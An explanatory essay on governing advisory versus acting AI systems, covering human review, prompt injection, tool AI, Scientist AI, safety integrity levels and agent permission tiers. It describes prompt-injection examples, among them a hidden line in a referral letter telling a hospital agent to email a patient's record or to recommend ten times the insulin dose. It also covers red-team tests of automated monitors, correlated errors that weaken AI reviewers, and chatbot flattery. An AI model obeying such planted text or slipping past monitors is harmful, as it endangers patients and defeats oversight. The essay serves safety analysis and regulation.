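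The FDA's exemption covers drug interaction warnings, vaccination reminders and software that matches patients to treatment guidelines. If every developer first had to show how often physicians catch its software's errors, the cost might keep some useful tools out of hospitals. Testing even one reviewer can take thousands of recommendations, and a small company could hardly repeat that at every hospital that buys its software.

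A formal distinction between recommendations and decisions can also be a reasonable approximation. Reviewers in the experiments stopped some of the errors, so a lighter rule for advice has some basis. A legislator may prefer a simple rule that is roughly right to an accurate one that few companies can follow.

### The case against it

If the law treats an automated decision as a human one once someone signs it, companies can comply most cheaply by paying someone to sign. That rule would count even Anthropic's paid testers as human control, although most of them approved a dangerous command. Reviewers hired under it are likely to be worse on average than the volunteers in the experiments, because some employers will want the signature without the delay that checking causes.

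The person who signs off on a decision may also be blamed for it. An employee who has 20 seconds per case and sees only the computer's summary can't realistically correct it, but formally makes the decision. The person affected is no better off, because the company can point to the employee and the supplier can point to the company, much as SCHUFA pointed to its customers.

A rule that developers can apply in advance is less useful if it tests for the wrong thing. This objection applies mainly to rules that treat a signature as proof of review. Other rules can set conditions that an inspector can verify, by checking the design to see whether a screen shows the underlying data and the workload to see whether the reviewer has time to read it. The FDA and California already use conditions of this kind.

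Regulators could keep such conditions for admitting a system to the lighter category, then ask for evidence of how much people rely on it once it is in use. A company that claims an exemption because people review its system's recommendations could report how often reviewers change a recommendation and how many planted errors they catch. None of these laws generally requires companies to report the second figure.

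## Reasons to govern acting systems more strictly, and replies

Suppose a hospital collected this evidence and found that nurses carry out nearly all of an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. It might still want stricter rules for a system that sets the pumps itself. Such a system can do more harm before anyone notices, reach more patients in a day, leave no nurse to answer for a wrong dose, and give an attacker direct control of a pump. These risks matter, but most depend on how people set up the system, and some advisory systems pose them too.

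### Speed and reversibility

The number of wrong actions a system takes before someone stops it is its rate of action multiplied by the time people take to notice. Suppose an agent starts paying invoices into the wrong account, and staff notice after ten minutes. At one payment every two seconds, it has made 300 wrong payments. If an employee had to approve each one and took 33 seconds, as volunteers did with Hossain and colleagues' best display, the total would be 18, even if the employee approved them all. A reviewer who catches no errors can therefore still limit the damage by slowing the system down.

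The protection shrinks as people approve faster. At eight seconds per decision, the pace of Yan's participants, the agent makes 75 wrong payments. If the employee approves whole batches with one click, the agent may make all 300. A company could also get the same protection without a reviewer if its software allowed only two payments a minute or held each payment for an hour so that staff could cancel it.

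Companies have a strong incentive to remove such delays. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen notes that if a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily in 2012 because of faulty software. A firm of that kind could not add many human checks and stay profitable, so people may not find a fault before the losses grow.

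Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes systems that use company databases to answer questions, increasingly for AI agents that act on figures no human has reviewed. The database system only provides information, but an error in its answer can lead to an order for spare parts within a second.

Wu still considers errors in actions worse, because people can contradict a wrong figure later, whereas an executed action has already happened. But once someone acts on the figure, that advantage is gone, and what matters is whether anyone can reverse the action. Replit's agent acted by itself, yet its user could restore the database. Nobody could undo the radiation delivered in Panama, where the planning program only advised.

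### Volume

A nurse can set only so many pumps in a shift, which limits the harm that bad advice to one nurse can do, while a system connected to every pump in the hospital has no such limit. But a popular adviser can have millions of users. If a health chatbot gives a million recommendations a day, one in 10,000 is dangerous, and users follow half of the dangerous ones, the result is 50 dangerous actions a day. An agent that adjusts pumps in one hospital 1,000 times a day would take one dangerous action a day, even if its rate of dangerous errors were ten times the chatbot's.

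The human step still helps, since the chatbot would cause 100 dangerous actions a day if it could act by itself. But the human step matters less than the number of people the system serves.

Advice can also do harm at scale even when each recommendation is right. Branwen mentions navigation apps, which can make traffic worse through an effect called Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by two routes. Each route has a motorway that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a bridge and 65 minutes in total.

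An app then finds a side street that lets drivers cross both bridges and skip the motorways. The first drivers to use it make the trip in about 40 minutes. Once all 4,000 follow the app, each bridge takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by changing route alone, because a driver who avoids one of the bridges spends 45 minutes on a motorway instead.

No driver received a wrong recommendation, so even a perfect reviewer in every car would not have helped. Only someone who saw the whole city's traffic could have noticed the problem.

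A widely used AI adviser can also give everyone the same wrong answer, whereas the doctors of a million different patients will make different mistakes. The developer can correct a shared mistake for all users at once, but only after discovering it.

### Accountability

A nurse who enters a dose into a pump can explain the decision, and may face discipline or a lawsuit if it was careless. The nurse therefore has a reason to check the dose, and the patient has someone to ask about it. If an AI system sets the pump itself, the hospital, the developer and whoever configured the software may all blame one another.

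But responsibility improves checking only if a check could reveal the error. In Wu's example, a sales manager wants to know which shop sold the most of a product. A language model writes the database query, and the manager sees only the answer, which looks equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. If the manager then sends stock to the wrong shop, punishing the manager won't make the next answer easier to check.

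Wu proposes asking people to confirm only what they can judge. The language model interprets the manager's question and restates it in plain words. Once the manager confirms the question, conventional software calculates the answer. The manager can then fairly be held responsible for the question, and the developer for the calculation. For agents, Wu would let a language model influence which action the system proposes but never which one it executes. The drawback is that the system has to decline any request its developers didn't provide for.

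People may also lose the ability to check an AI's advice. Branwen compares them to drivers who rely on GPS, and sees signs that work pressure was leading American military drone crews to give approval without proper review.

An organisation can also assign responsibility for an acting system by naming a person who approves the system's limits, examines its results and has the authority to switch it off. That person may be easier to hold responsible than a nurse with 20 seconds per dose, because the role allows enough time to do the job properly.

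### Prompt injection

An attacker can sometimes control a language model by planting instructions in the text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Suppose a hospital's agent reads referral letters, and one letter contains a hidden instruction to email the patient's record to an outside address. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the letter as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction too. If the agent has an email tool, it can send the record within seconds. A system without tools could at most ask a nurse to send it, and the nurse would probably question the request.

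Databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which attackers type commands into a form meant only for data. Programmers can prevent this by passing the data to the database separately from the command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models inherently do not distinguish between data and instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's explanation that a model simply predicts what comes next from all the text so far.

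The NCSC therefore suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. According to The Record, the centre expects some of the risk to remain whatever products a company buys, and says managing it may mean limiting what people use the models for.

Nobody had solved prompt injection by late 2026. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, called it "unresolved" in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). By August, criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). Training agents on more attacks doesn't necessarily help, since a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. *Your AI red team may be finding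 the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

Taking away an agent's tools doesn't remove the danger, because attackers can manipulate advice too. The hidden line might claim that the patient needs unusually high doses, which might lead the system to recommend ten units of insulin instead of one. The attack succeeds if the nurse enters that dose. Judging by Hossain and colleagues' experiment, requiring approval might stop roughly half to three quarters of such attacks.

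Tools do give an attacker more options. Someone who manipulates an adviser has to get it to recommend something a person will find plausible, whereas someone who hijacks an agent can use any of its tools, including ones whose effects nobody sees. How much this matters depends on the tools and on who can write the text that the system reads. An attacker has many ways to inject prompts into an adviser that reads the open web, but no obvious way to inject them into a system that controls insulin pumps and reads only glucose values from a sensor.

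### Karnofsky's tool AI

A similar dispute is about whether AI far more capable than people would be safer if it only answered questions. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then summarises the result for a person, while an agent carries out the action.

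Google Maps is Karnofsky's main example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out in nearly all existing software, so they could probably build even a very capable AI that only does the first. He argued that people could then examine its plans with no reason to fear deliberate deception.

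*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might find two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a tool would leave people free to reject it.

Anyone would reject that plan, but flaws in a long technical plan are harder to see. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong, who pointed out that a summary might leave out an important drawback or make the plan look as attractive as possible. A commenter on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, added that most of the benefit would come from complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them.

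Critics also doubted that a very capable AI could do without goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example when it plans how to acquire knowledge. Karnofsky replied that this argument was vague and did not address the comparison with ordinary software.

Branwen's main objection is that tools will become agents. People want tasks done rather than advice on how to do them, so companies that sell agents should usually beat those that sell advice. Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, since they can choose which data to collect and how much computation to use on a problem. And because an agent can always decline to act, it should in principle do at least as well as a tool.

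Chess shows how the human role can shrink. When people and computers first played as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake.

The same thing happens in ordinary office work. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described routinely writing programs that answer a question, then letting them act once the answers prove reliable. Many Claude Code users did much the same when they turned off permission prompts. Karnofsky suggested that people could skip some reviews of an AI's requests for data once those steps had clearly worked.

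This pressure is a reason to regulate acting systems more strictly even where advice is equally risky. Branwen concedes that regulation could slow the adoption of agents. Stricter requirements for agents would make it relatively cheaper to keep a person involved, which would preserve the option of refusing and perhaps some human skill. But companies might keep the person in name only.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

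*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious AI that only answers, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it. The proposal starts from the claim that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and could only estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

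Developers would label most of the model's training text as something a person said, not as fact, to get the model to explain human claims and motives instead of imitating them. They would also never reward the model for what happens after it gives an answer, so it would have no incentive to influence events.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous model:

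probability of a dangerous model ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible untrained models were grouped by how well they happen to meet the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous models in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training selects for harm. Experiments still have to test both assumptions.

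Even if the argument is correct, it would not justify lighter rules for a dosing adviser. It concerns hidden goals, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes. A single wrong insulin dose is that kind of mistake. The argument also does not cover misuse, prompt injection or agents that people build on top of the model.

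An advisory system could easily be turned into an agent. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could keep asking the system what an agent would do next and have other software carry out the answers. The model itself would not change, just as a dosing model stays the same when a hospital connects it to a pump.

Bengio now plans to build an agent too. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he acknowledged the demand for agents and described how to make one from the predictor. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as calling the pressure to automate work "irresistible".

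In the meantime, LawZero wants to use the predictor to check other companies' agents. The predictor would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The predictor would only give information, but if its estimate were too low, the software could allow a disastrous action. In the engineers' terms, the predictor would be part of a safety function, so it would make no sense to hold it to a lighter standard because it only advises.

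### Persuasion

Advice can be harder to control than action when it changes what people believe. A payment made by an AI system leaves a record, and a bank can often reverse it. If a chatbot persuades a user to distrust a vaccine or a candidate, the log contains the conversation but not its effect, and the user may not realise that the chatbot changed their mind. They may have voted or fallen ill before anyone notices.

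Hundreds of millions of people already consult AI on therapy, political opinions and how to treat others, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours. If 100 million voters used a chatbot that changed one vote in 1,000, it would shift 100,000 votes, even if no single conversation looked alarming. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal lists tailored propaganda among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, even though it would only answer questions.

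A chatbot can persuade people without anyone intending it to. Developers often train chatbots on users' approval, which can teach the chatbots to flatter. Bengio and colleagues note that flattery can harm vulnerable people when a chatbot confirms their dangerous beliefs or plans.

Even an honest forecast can change events. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there, and the bank will survive. Either prediction would be accurate, but the choice between them decides what happens to the bank. One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if it had no influence. The 2026 paper proposes that separate software choose among self-fulfilling predictions, using explicit criteria that auditors can inspect.

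None of this justifies strict rules for all advice. Friends, newspapers and advertisers persuade people too, and a government that decides which opinions a chatbot may express could do more damage than the chatbot. Agents can also persuade, for example by sending thousands of emails. Developers could still measure persuasion by randomly varying a model's answers to consenting users and surveying those users' opinions before and after. It would be reasonable to ask for such tests of a chatbot that advises millions of voters, but not of an agent that sorts one person's files.

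### What regulators could limit directly

| Concern | Does it arise only when a system acts by itself? | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No, people can approve in batches and software can act on advice | A maximum rate or a waiting period |
| Scale | No, an adviser can have millions of users | Monitoring of combined effects, and a gradual release |
| Irreversible harm | No, people also carry out irreversible advice | Backups, or extra checks before the action |
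| Accountability | No, but a person who executes is easier to identify | A named person with the time and means to check |
| Attackers | No, but tools make the effect immediate | Limits on tools for systems that read outside text |
| Persuasion | No, it is mainly a risk of advice | Tests of how answers change users' opinions |

Suppose an advising system and an acting system work at the same pace, serve the same patients, read the same trusted data and have the same doses available. The acting system is then riskier only because it can give a dose without anyone agreeing first. How much riskier it is depends on how often reviewers miss errors. In the experiments, reviewers cut the risk to about a quarter at best.

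Direct limits also provide much of the certainty that makes a formal line between advising and acting attractive. A developer knows before release how many payments a minute its system can make, which tools it can use and whose text it reads. An inspector can check all three without measuring how much anyone relies on the system.

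## Where these methods break down for language models

The chemical plant example assumed that engineers knew how often the AI system was wrong and how many of its errors were dangerous. Engineers can measure these rates for a valve or a sensor, but they usually have no reliable figures for a language model, whether it advises or acts.

### Failure rates and failure-free hours

A relay wears out at random, and engineers can estimate how often by watching thousands of identical relays. A programming mistake is systematic, so the software fails every time the same conditions occur. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that the numerical targets for each SIL apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe development methods for each SIL but don't specify how effective those methods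 have to be.

The Department of Defense likewise relies on rigorous development, because most software is specific to one application and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for hardware. But even the code analysis it requires at the strictest index helps little with a language model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers learned in training, which nobody can review line by line. Testing can't fully make up for this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that people who need very high confidence in a system must also thoroughly understand how it works inside.

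Braband and Schäbe suggest treating an AI system's errors as random, so they give the algorithm a share of the permitted failures. IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4, but Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning about AI that corrects faults in a control system, not about AI that does the system's normal work.

The developer still has to show that the errors stay within that share, for example with a record of use without failures. Braband and Schäbe cite a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and note that such records are hard to accumulate.

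The figure for SIL 4 follows from a statistical rule. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour, with 95% confidence. After 300 million hours, this upper bound is one failure per 100 million hours, the limit for SIL 4. By the same rule, 300,000 hours would be enough for SIL 1, so the figure of 3 million hours seems to include a tenfold margin.

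A hospital with 50 dosing screens running day and night would need almost seven years to collect 3 million hours, and eight months to collect 300,000. Few AI models stay current that long. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The 50 screens would collect fewer than 60,000 hours in that time.

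A popular model could collect the 3 million hours much faster, since 100,000 copies in constant use would take 30 hours. But Braband and Schäbe require that all copies work in similar environments, so time spent drafting emails would not count towards insulin dosing. Somebody would also have to notice every dangerous failure, and the hospital in Panama took months to find a single repeated error.

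A developer also cannot assume that an old record applies to a new version. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed far less often than its predecessor when it did not know an answer (51% instead of 92%). Updates can also make a model worse at a particular job. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than the previous version on the firm's general index but 14 points lower on one coding test, because it left out key facts more often (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). A model's score can also change with its settings. On a test with long professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at an even higher setting.

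A hospital could keep one version for years, if the developer continued to offer it, but would then miss any improvements.

It could also test each new version on past cases instead of waiting for a record. Suppose the dosing system makes one recommendation every two hours. The hourly limit for SIL 1 then allows at most one dangerous recommendation in 50,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 cases without a dangerous error, which a computer could work through quickly. SIL 4 would take 150 million. The cases must resemble those of future patients, and someone must know the safe dose for each one. Testing may therefore be realistic for a narrow task at SIL 1, but hardly at SIL 4.

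### What a benchmark's error rate measures

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partly correct answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

In November 2026, this guessing rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

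A rate of 4% would fall within the range for SIL 1 if it were a probability of failure on demand. But it covers only questions that the model could not answer correctly. The share of all questions it gets wrong also depends on how much it knows:

share wrong = (1 − share answered correctly) × guessing rate

Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 54, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. A model with a guessing rate of 59% would do better than that on easier questions. If it answered 99% of them correctly, only 0.6% of its answers would be wrong.

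Artificial Analysis aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident. A hospital's system, by contrast, might be able to look up a drug's maximum dose, and its instructions might never mention declining to answer.

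The results also depend on which questions are asked. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 wrongly, for a net score of 40. If the firm removes 300 questions that the model got right, the score drops to 14. The share of questions answered wrongly rises from 20% to 29%, while the guessing rate stays at 50%. Because the questions changed, it is also hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra really guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did in September.

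Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of models to questions of different difficulty. They also found that different developers' models led in different fields.

The guessing rate is still useful to a hospital because declining to answer is usually safer than guessing wrongly, just as a blank dosing screen is safer than a wrong number. A hospital might therefore prefer a model that gives fewer correct answers but guesses less often. To estimate the risk to its patients, though, it would have to count the dangerous doses the model recommends in cases like its own.

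### Attackers choose the input

Even a perfect test on past cases would not account for people who try to make the system fail. According to IEC's guide, IEC 61508 does not cover the precautions needed against unauthorised persons. The standard's 2010 edition calls for engineers to analyse security threats if they can reasonably foresee an attack, but a SIL does not measure how well a system resists one.

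Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one input in a million. That failure rate is very low if inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds such an input can send it every time, raising the failure rate to 100%. Prompt injection works this way, since the attacker writes text that the model reads.

Engineers handle deliberate attacks under a separate series of standards, IEC 62443, which covers the security of industrial control systems. It also has four levels, but they describe the attacker a system should withstand:

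| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, such knowledge and strong motivation |

Engineers divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and control every connection between them. They set a target security level for each zone and compare it with the level the zone actually achieves. They can't convert security levels into safety integrity levels (SILs), or the reverse. A shutdown system could reach SIL 3 because its parts rarely fail, yet only security level 1 because anyone on the office network can switch it off.

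The referral letters that the hospital agent reads would come from a zone with little protection, while the patient records and pumps would be in zones with more. Since the agent may obey instructions hidden in a letter, the hospital can't rely on the model to keep the zones apart. The hospital would have to restrict the connection between them, for example by letting the agent that reads letters write only to a draft folder.

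Attackers also undermine the independence between safeguards that layer of protection analysis requires, because the same letter can deceive both the agent and a second model that reviews its work.

### A second model as reviewer

Two models can make the same mistake even when no attacker causes it, because they learned from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark results, when two models answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

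Models from the same developer made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. Using a reviewer model from a different developer may therefore help less than it seems to. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

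The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of errors a reviewer would miss. Suppose a reviewing model answers each question itself and raises an alarm whenever its answer differs from the first model's. If it errs on 10% of questions, independently of the first model, and picks at random among three wrong answers, it misses about 3% of the first model's errors, which reduces the risk of an undetected error about thirtyfold. But if the questions the first model gets wrong are also hard for the reviewer, so that it gets half of them wrong and 60% of those wrong answers match, it misses 30% of the errors and the risk falls only about threefold.

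That could still be better than a human review, since most human reviewers in the experiments did worse. Anthropic's automated check, for example, stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. But researchers had planted those commands, so the result doesn't show how often the check would miss mistakes the agent and the check have in common. To measure that, a developer would need to test the check on mistakes the agent actually made.

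### Agents without a defined function

An engineer has to describe the safety function before assigning it a SIL. For the rotating blade, IEC's guide specifies when the brake must engage and how quickly the blade must stop. No such description exists for an agent whose job is to "handle the ward's correspondence". The agent might summarise one letter and cancel an operation because of a request in another.

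Adler and Klaes describe a similar problem with mobile robots. A robot that only makes emergency stops has a fairly simple safety function. One that swerves around people must predict how they will move. In an open yard, its designers may also overlook some kinds of moving objects, such as bicycles. The robot could then do exactly what the designers specified and still cause an accident.

Agents also take many steps. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors can accumulate as an agent repeatedly observes, decides and acts. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of an error that nobody corrects, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error. Developers can therefore learn little about whole tasks from the failure rate for single steps, and they may not know in advance how many steps a task will take.

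In 2004, the IEC acknowledged in its guide that most programmable systems are too complex for engineers to identify every failure or test all possible behaviour. Language models make this problem much worse, but some of the old remedies still help.

### Restricting the function and guarding the model

The simplest remedy is to narrow the model's task. A hospital could use it only to propose insulin rates for adults with a recent glucose reading. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how engineers of automated vehicles define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and switch to a safe fallback. The dosing system could hand over to the nurse whenever the patient was a child or had no recent reading. Engineers could then list the hazards and assign a safety integrity level (SIL), although the hospital would lose much of the flexibility that makes a general model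 attractive.

Another remedy is to put a simple guard around the unchanged model. Braband and Schäbe's separate checker is one example, and LDRA's *How software segregation minimizes the impact of AI/ML on safety critical software* uses the term "guardian applications" for such guards. IEC describes systems of "low complexity", in which engineers know how each part can fail and can completely determine what happens when one does. A guard that blocks insulin rates above six units per hour could be nearly that simple, even if the model behind it has billions of parameters.

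With a checker, engineers don't need to know the model's error rate nearly as precisely. In the chemical plant without human review, the checker needed SIL 2, with a permitted failure probability of 0.002. If the model made ten times as many dangerous errors as the team assumed, that limit would fall to 0.0002, which is SIL 3. A team whose estimate could be off by a factor of ten can therefore choose a checker one level stricter.

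But a guard stops only what its rule covers. The six-unit limit blocks a rate of ten units but lets through five for a patient who needs one. A limit of two units would catch that error, but would also block the right dose for patients who need more. A guard based on each patient's condition could do better, but it might need AI, and engineers would then face the original problem again. Adler and Klaes describe this trade-off for robots, where a permanent speed limit is simple but slows the work, while a limit that applies only near people depends on detecting them.

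Blocking can also be dangerous. Adler and Klaes warn that even a shutdown can cause harm in some situations. Some patients with diabetes need a continuous supply of insulin, so a guard that stopped the pump after every suspicious recommendation could injure them. The guard should probably return the pump to a safe rate and call a nurse.

Guards suit some acting systems better than many advisory ones. Software can compare the number in a pump command with a limit, but no simple program can tell whether three paragraphs of advice about chest pain are safe. An advisory system may therefore rely more on its human reviewer. The developer can reduce this difference by having the adviser give its recommendation in a fixed format, such as a drug, a dose and a time.

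### Safety cases and AI integrity levels

Where no simple guard is enough, Adler and Klaes propose a safety case, which they call by the more general term "assurance case". It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the supporting evidence and assumptions. In one of their examples, an infrared camera detects workers near a machine. The argument assumes that the camera can detect body heat through clothing, so the factory may have to restrict what workers wear. A checklist of development methods might not have revealed that assumption.

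A safety case for the dosing adviser might claim that no patient will receive more than a certain dose. The evidence could include tests of the guard, results on past patients and the nurses' measured miss rate. The hospital would also have to state which version of the model the argument covers and review the argument after each update. But a developer can write a persuasive argument for an unsafe system, and the auditor needs enough expertise to notice what is missing.

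Other researchers want to adapt integrity levels to AI. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "AI-SIL". Engineers first determine the SIL in the usual way, then combine it with the complexity of the AI's task. Complexity depends on how varied the inputs are and how open-ended the right output is. The resulting level determines which development and testing methods the engineers should use.

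A model that reads one glucose value and chooses among five insulin rates would presumably have low complexity, while one that reads a patient's entire record and writes a treatment plan would have high complexity. The second model would therefore need more rigorous work at the same SIL. Having a physician review the plan would not make the task simpler, but it might lower the SIL that engineers start from.

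Adler and Klaes doubt that levels of this kind can match the existing ones. A method for AI at SIL 3 should be as effective as the methods for ordinary software at SIL 3, but the standards don't specify how effective those are. Adler and Klaes also noted in 2022 that AI models typically misclassified between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases on common tasks, while SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Current models may do better on many tasks, but developers still have to show this for each task.

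Work on common rules continues. Pai (2023) reported in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* that aviation committees were drafting guidance on developing AI for aircraft. The first issue was to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use, which leaves out much of how developers train language models. Al-Refai and colleagues call for graded certification of AI agents, like the schemes in aviation and the car industry. They found that power systems, vehicles, computing and communication networks all lack standard ways to test whether agents are trustworthy, so a certifier would not yet have an agreed test for each grade.

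## Setting permission tiers for AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents have to decide, before there are agreed tests, which tool calls an agent may make freely, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Several schemes published or revised in 2026 offer guidance, but they sort calls by different criteria and mostly lack supporting evidence. Stricter rules, modelled on the methods for assigning safety integrity levels (SILs), would tie each permission to the damage a call could do and to proof that the safeguards work.

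### Schemes in use in 2026

Claude Code, the coding agent whose users approve 97% of its requests, has the most detailed scheme. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In manual mode, the agent can read files freely but needs approval for most other actions. A second mode also lets it edit files and run common file commands inside the project folder. In plan mode, it can explore the project and propose changes but not make them. "Don't ask" mode limits it to actions the user approved in advance. "Bypass permissions" mode allows nearly everything, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines.

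The sixth is auto mode, the automated checking that became the default for many users in August. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on all plans, according to Anthropic. A second AI model checks every action that isn't clearly routine. By default it blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion from cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session, but the agent may delete jobs it created in the same session. Auto mode sorts actions by what they could damage, while the older modes sort them mainly by whether the agent reads or writes.

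Anthropic has evidence that the automated check works, but not that six modes are the right way to divide permissions. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that paid testers mostly approved. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat the check with planted attacks. Anthropic reports that the miss rate in those tests fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check.

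Another of Anthropic's tests provides little evidence of how well auto mode's checks work, because almost all the attacks failed even without them. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the company's newest models in auto mode, but only about one in 1,100 succeeded with the checks switched off. In the same tests, OpenAI's equivalent check for its Codex agent cut the success rate from 19% to 6%.

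Governments have started to publish guidance too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with five partner agencies in May. IMDA's framework separates the severity of an agent's mistakes from their likelihood. Mistakes are worse if the agent can write data as well as read it, handles sensitive data or takes actions that are hard to reverse. They are more likely if the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps or outsiders can reach it.

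IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Citing the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, it also describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every step to a person only observing.

*Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy, modelled on those for self-driving cars. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. At level 0 the AI only informs people. At level 1 a person approves each action, and at level 2 a person approves a whole plan. At level 3 the agent acts freely within limits. For example, it may approve expenses of up to $1,000. At level 4 people mostly watch for anomalies. At level 5 the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis does not consider suitable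 for companies today.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission modes | Reading or writing, and possible damage in auto mode | Tests of the automated check |
| IMDA, risk factors | Consequence, reversibility, autonomy and exposure to outsiders | None on accidents |
| IMDA, human involvement | Autonomy | None on accidents |
| Reavis, six levels | Autonomy | None on accidents |

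Reavis calls the risk at level 0 "minimal" because the AI can't act. The radiotherapy planning program in Panama would have been at level 0. But Reavis adds that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and suggests combining the levels with what an agent can do.

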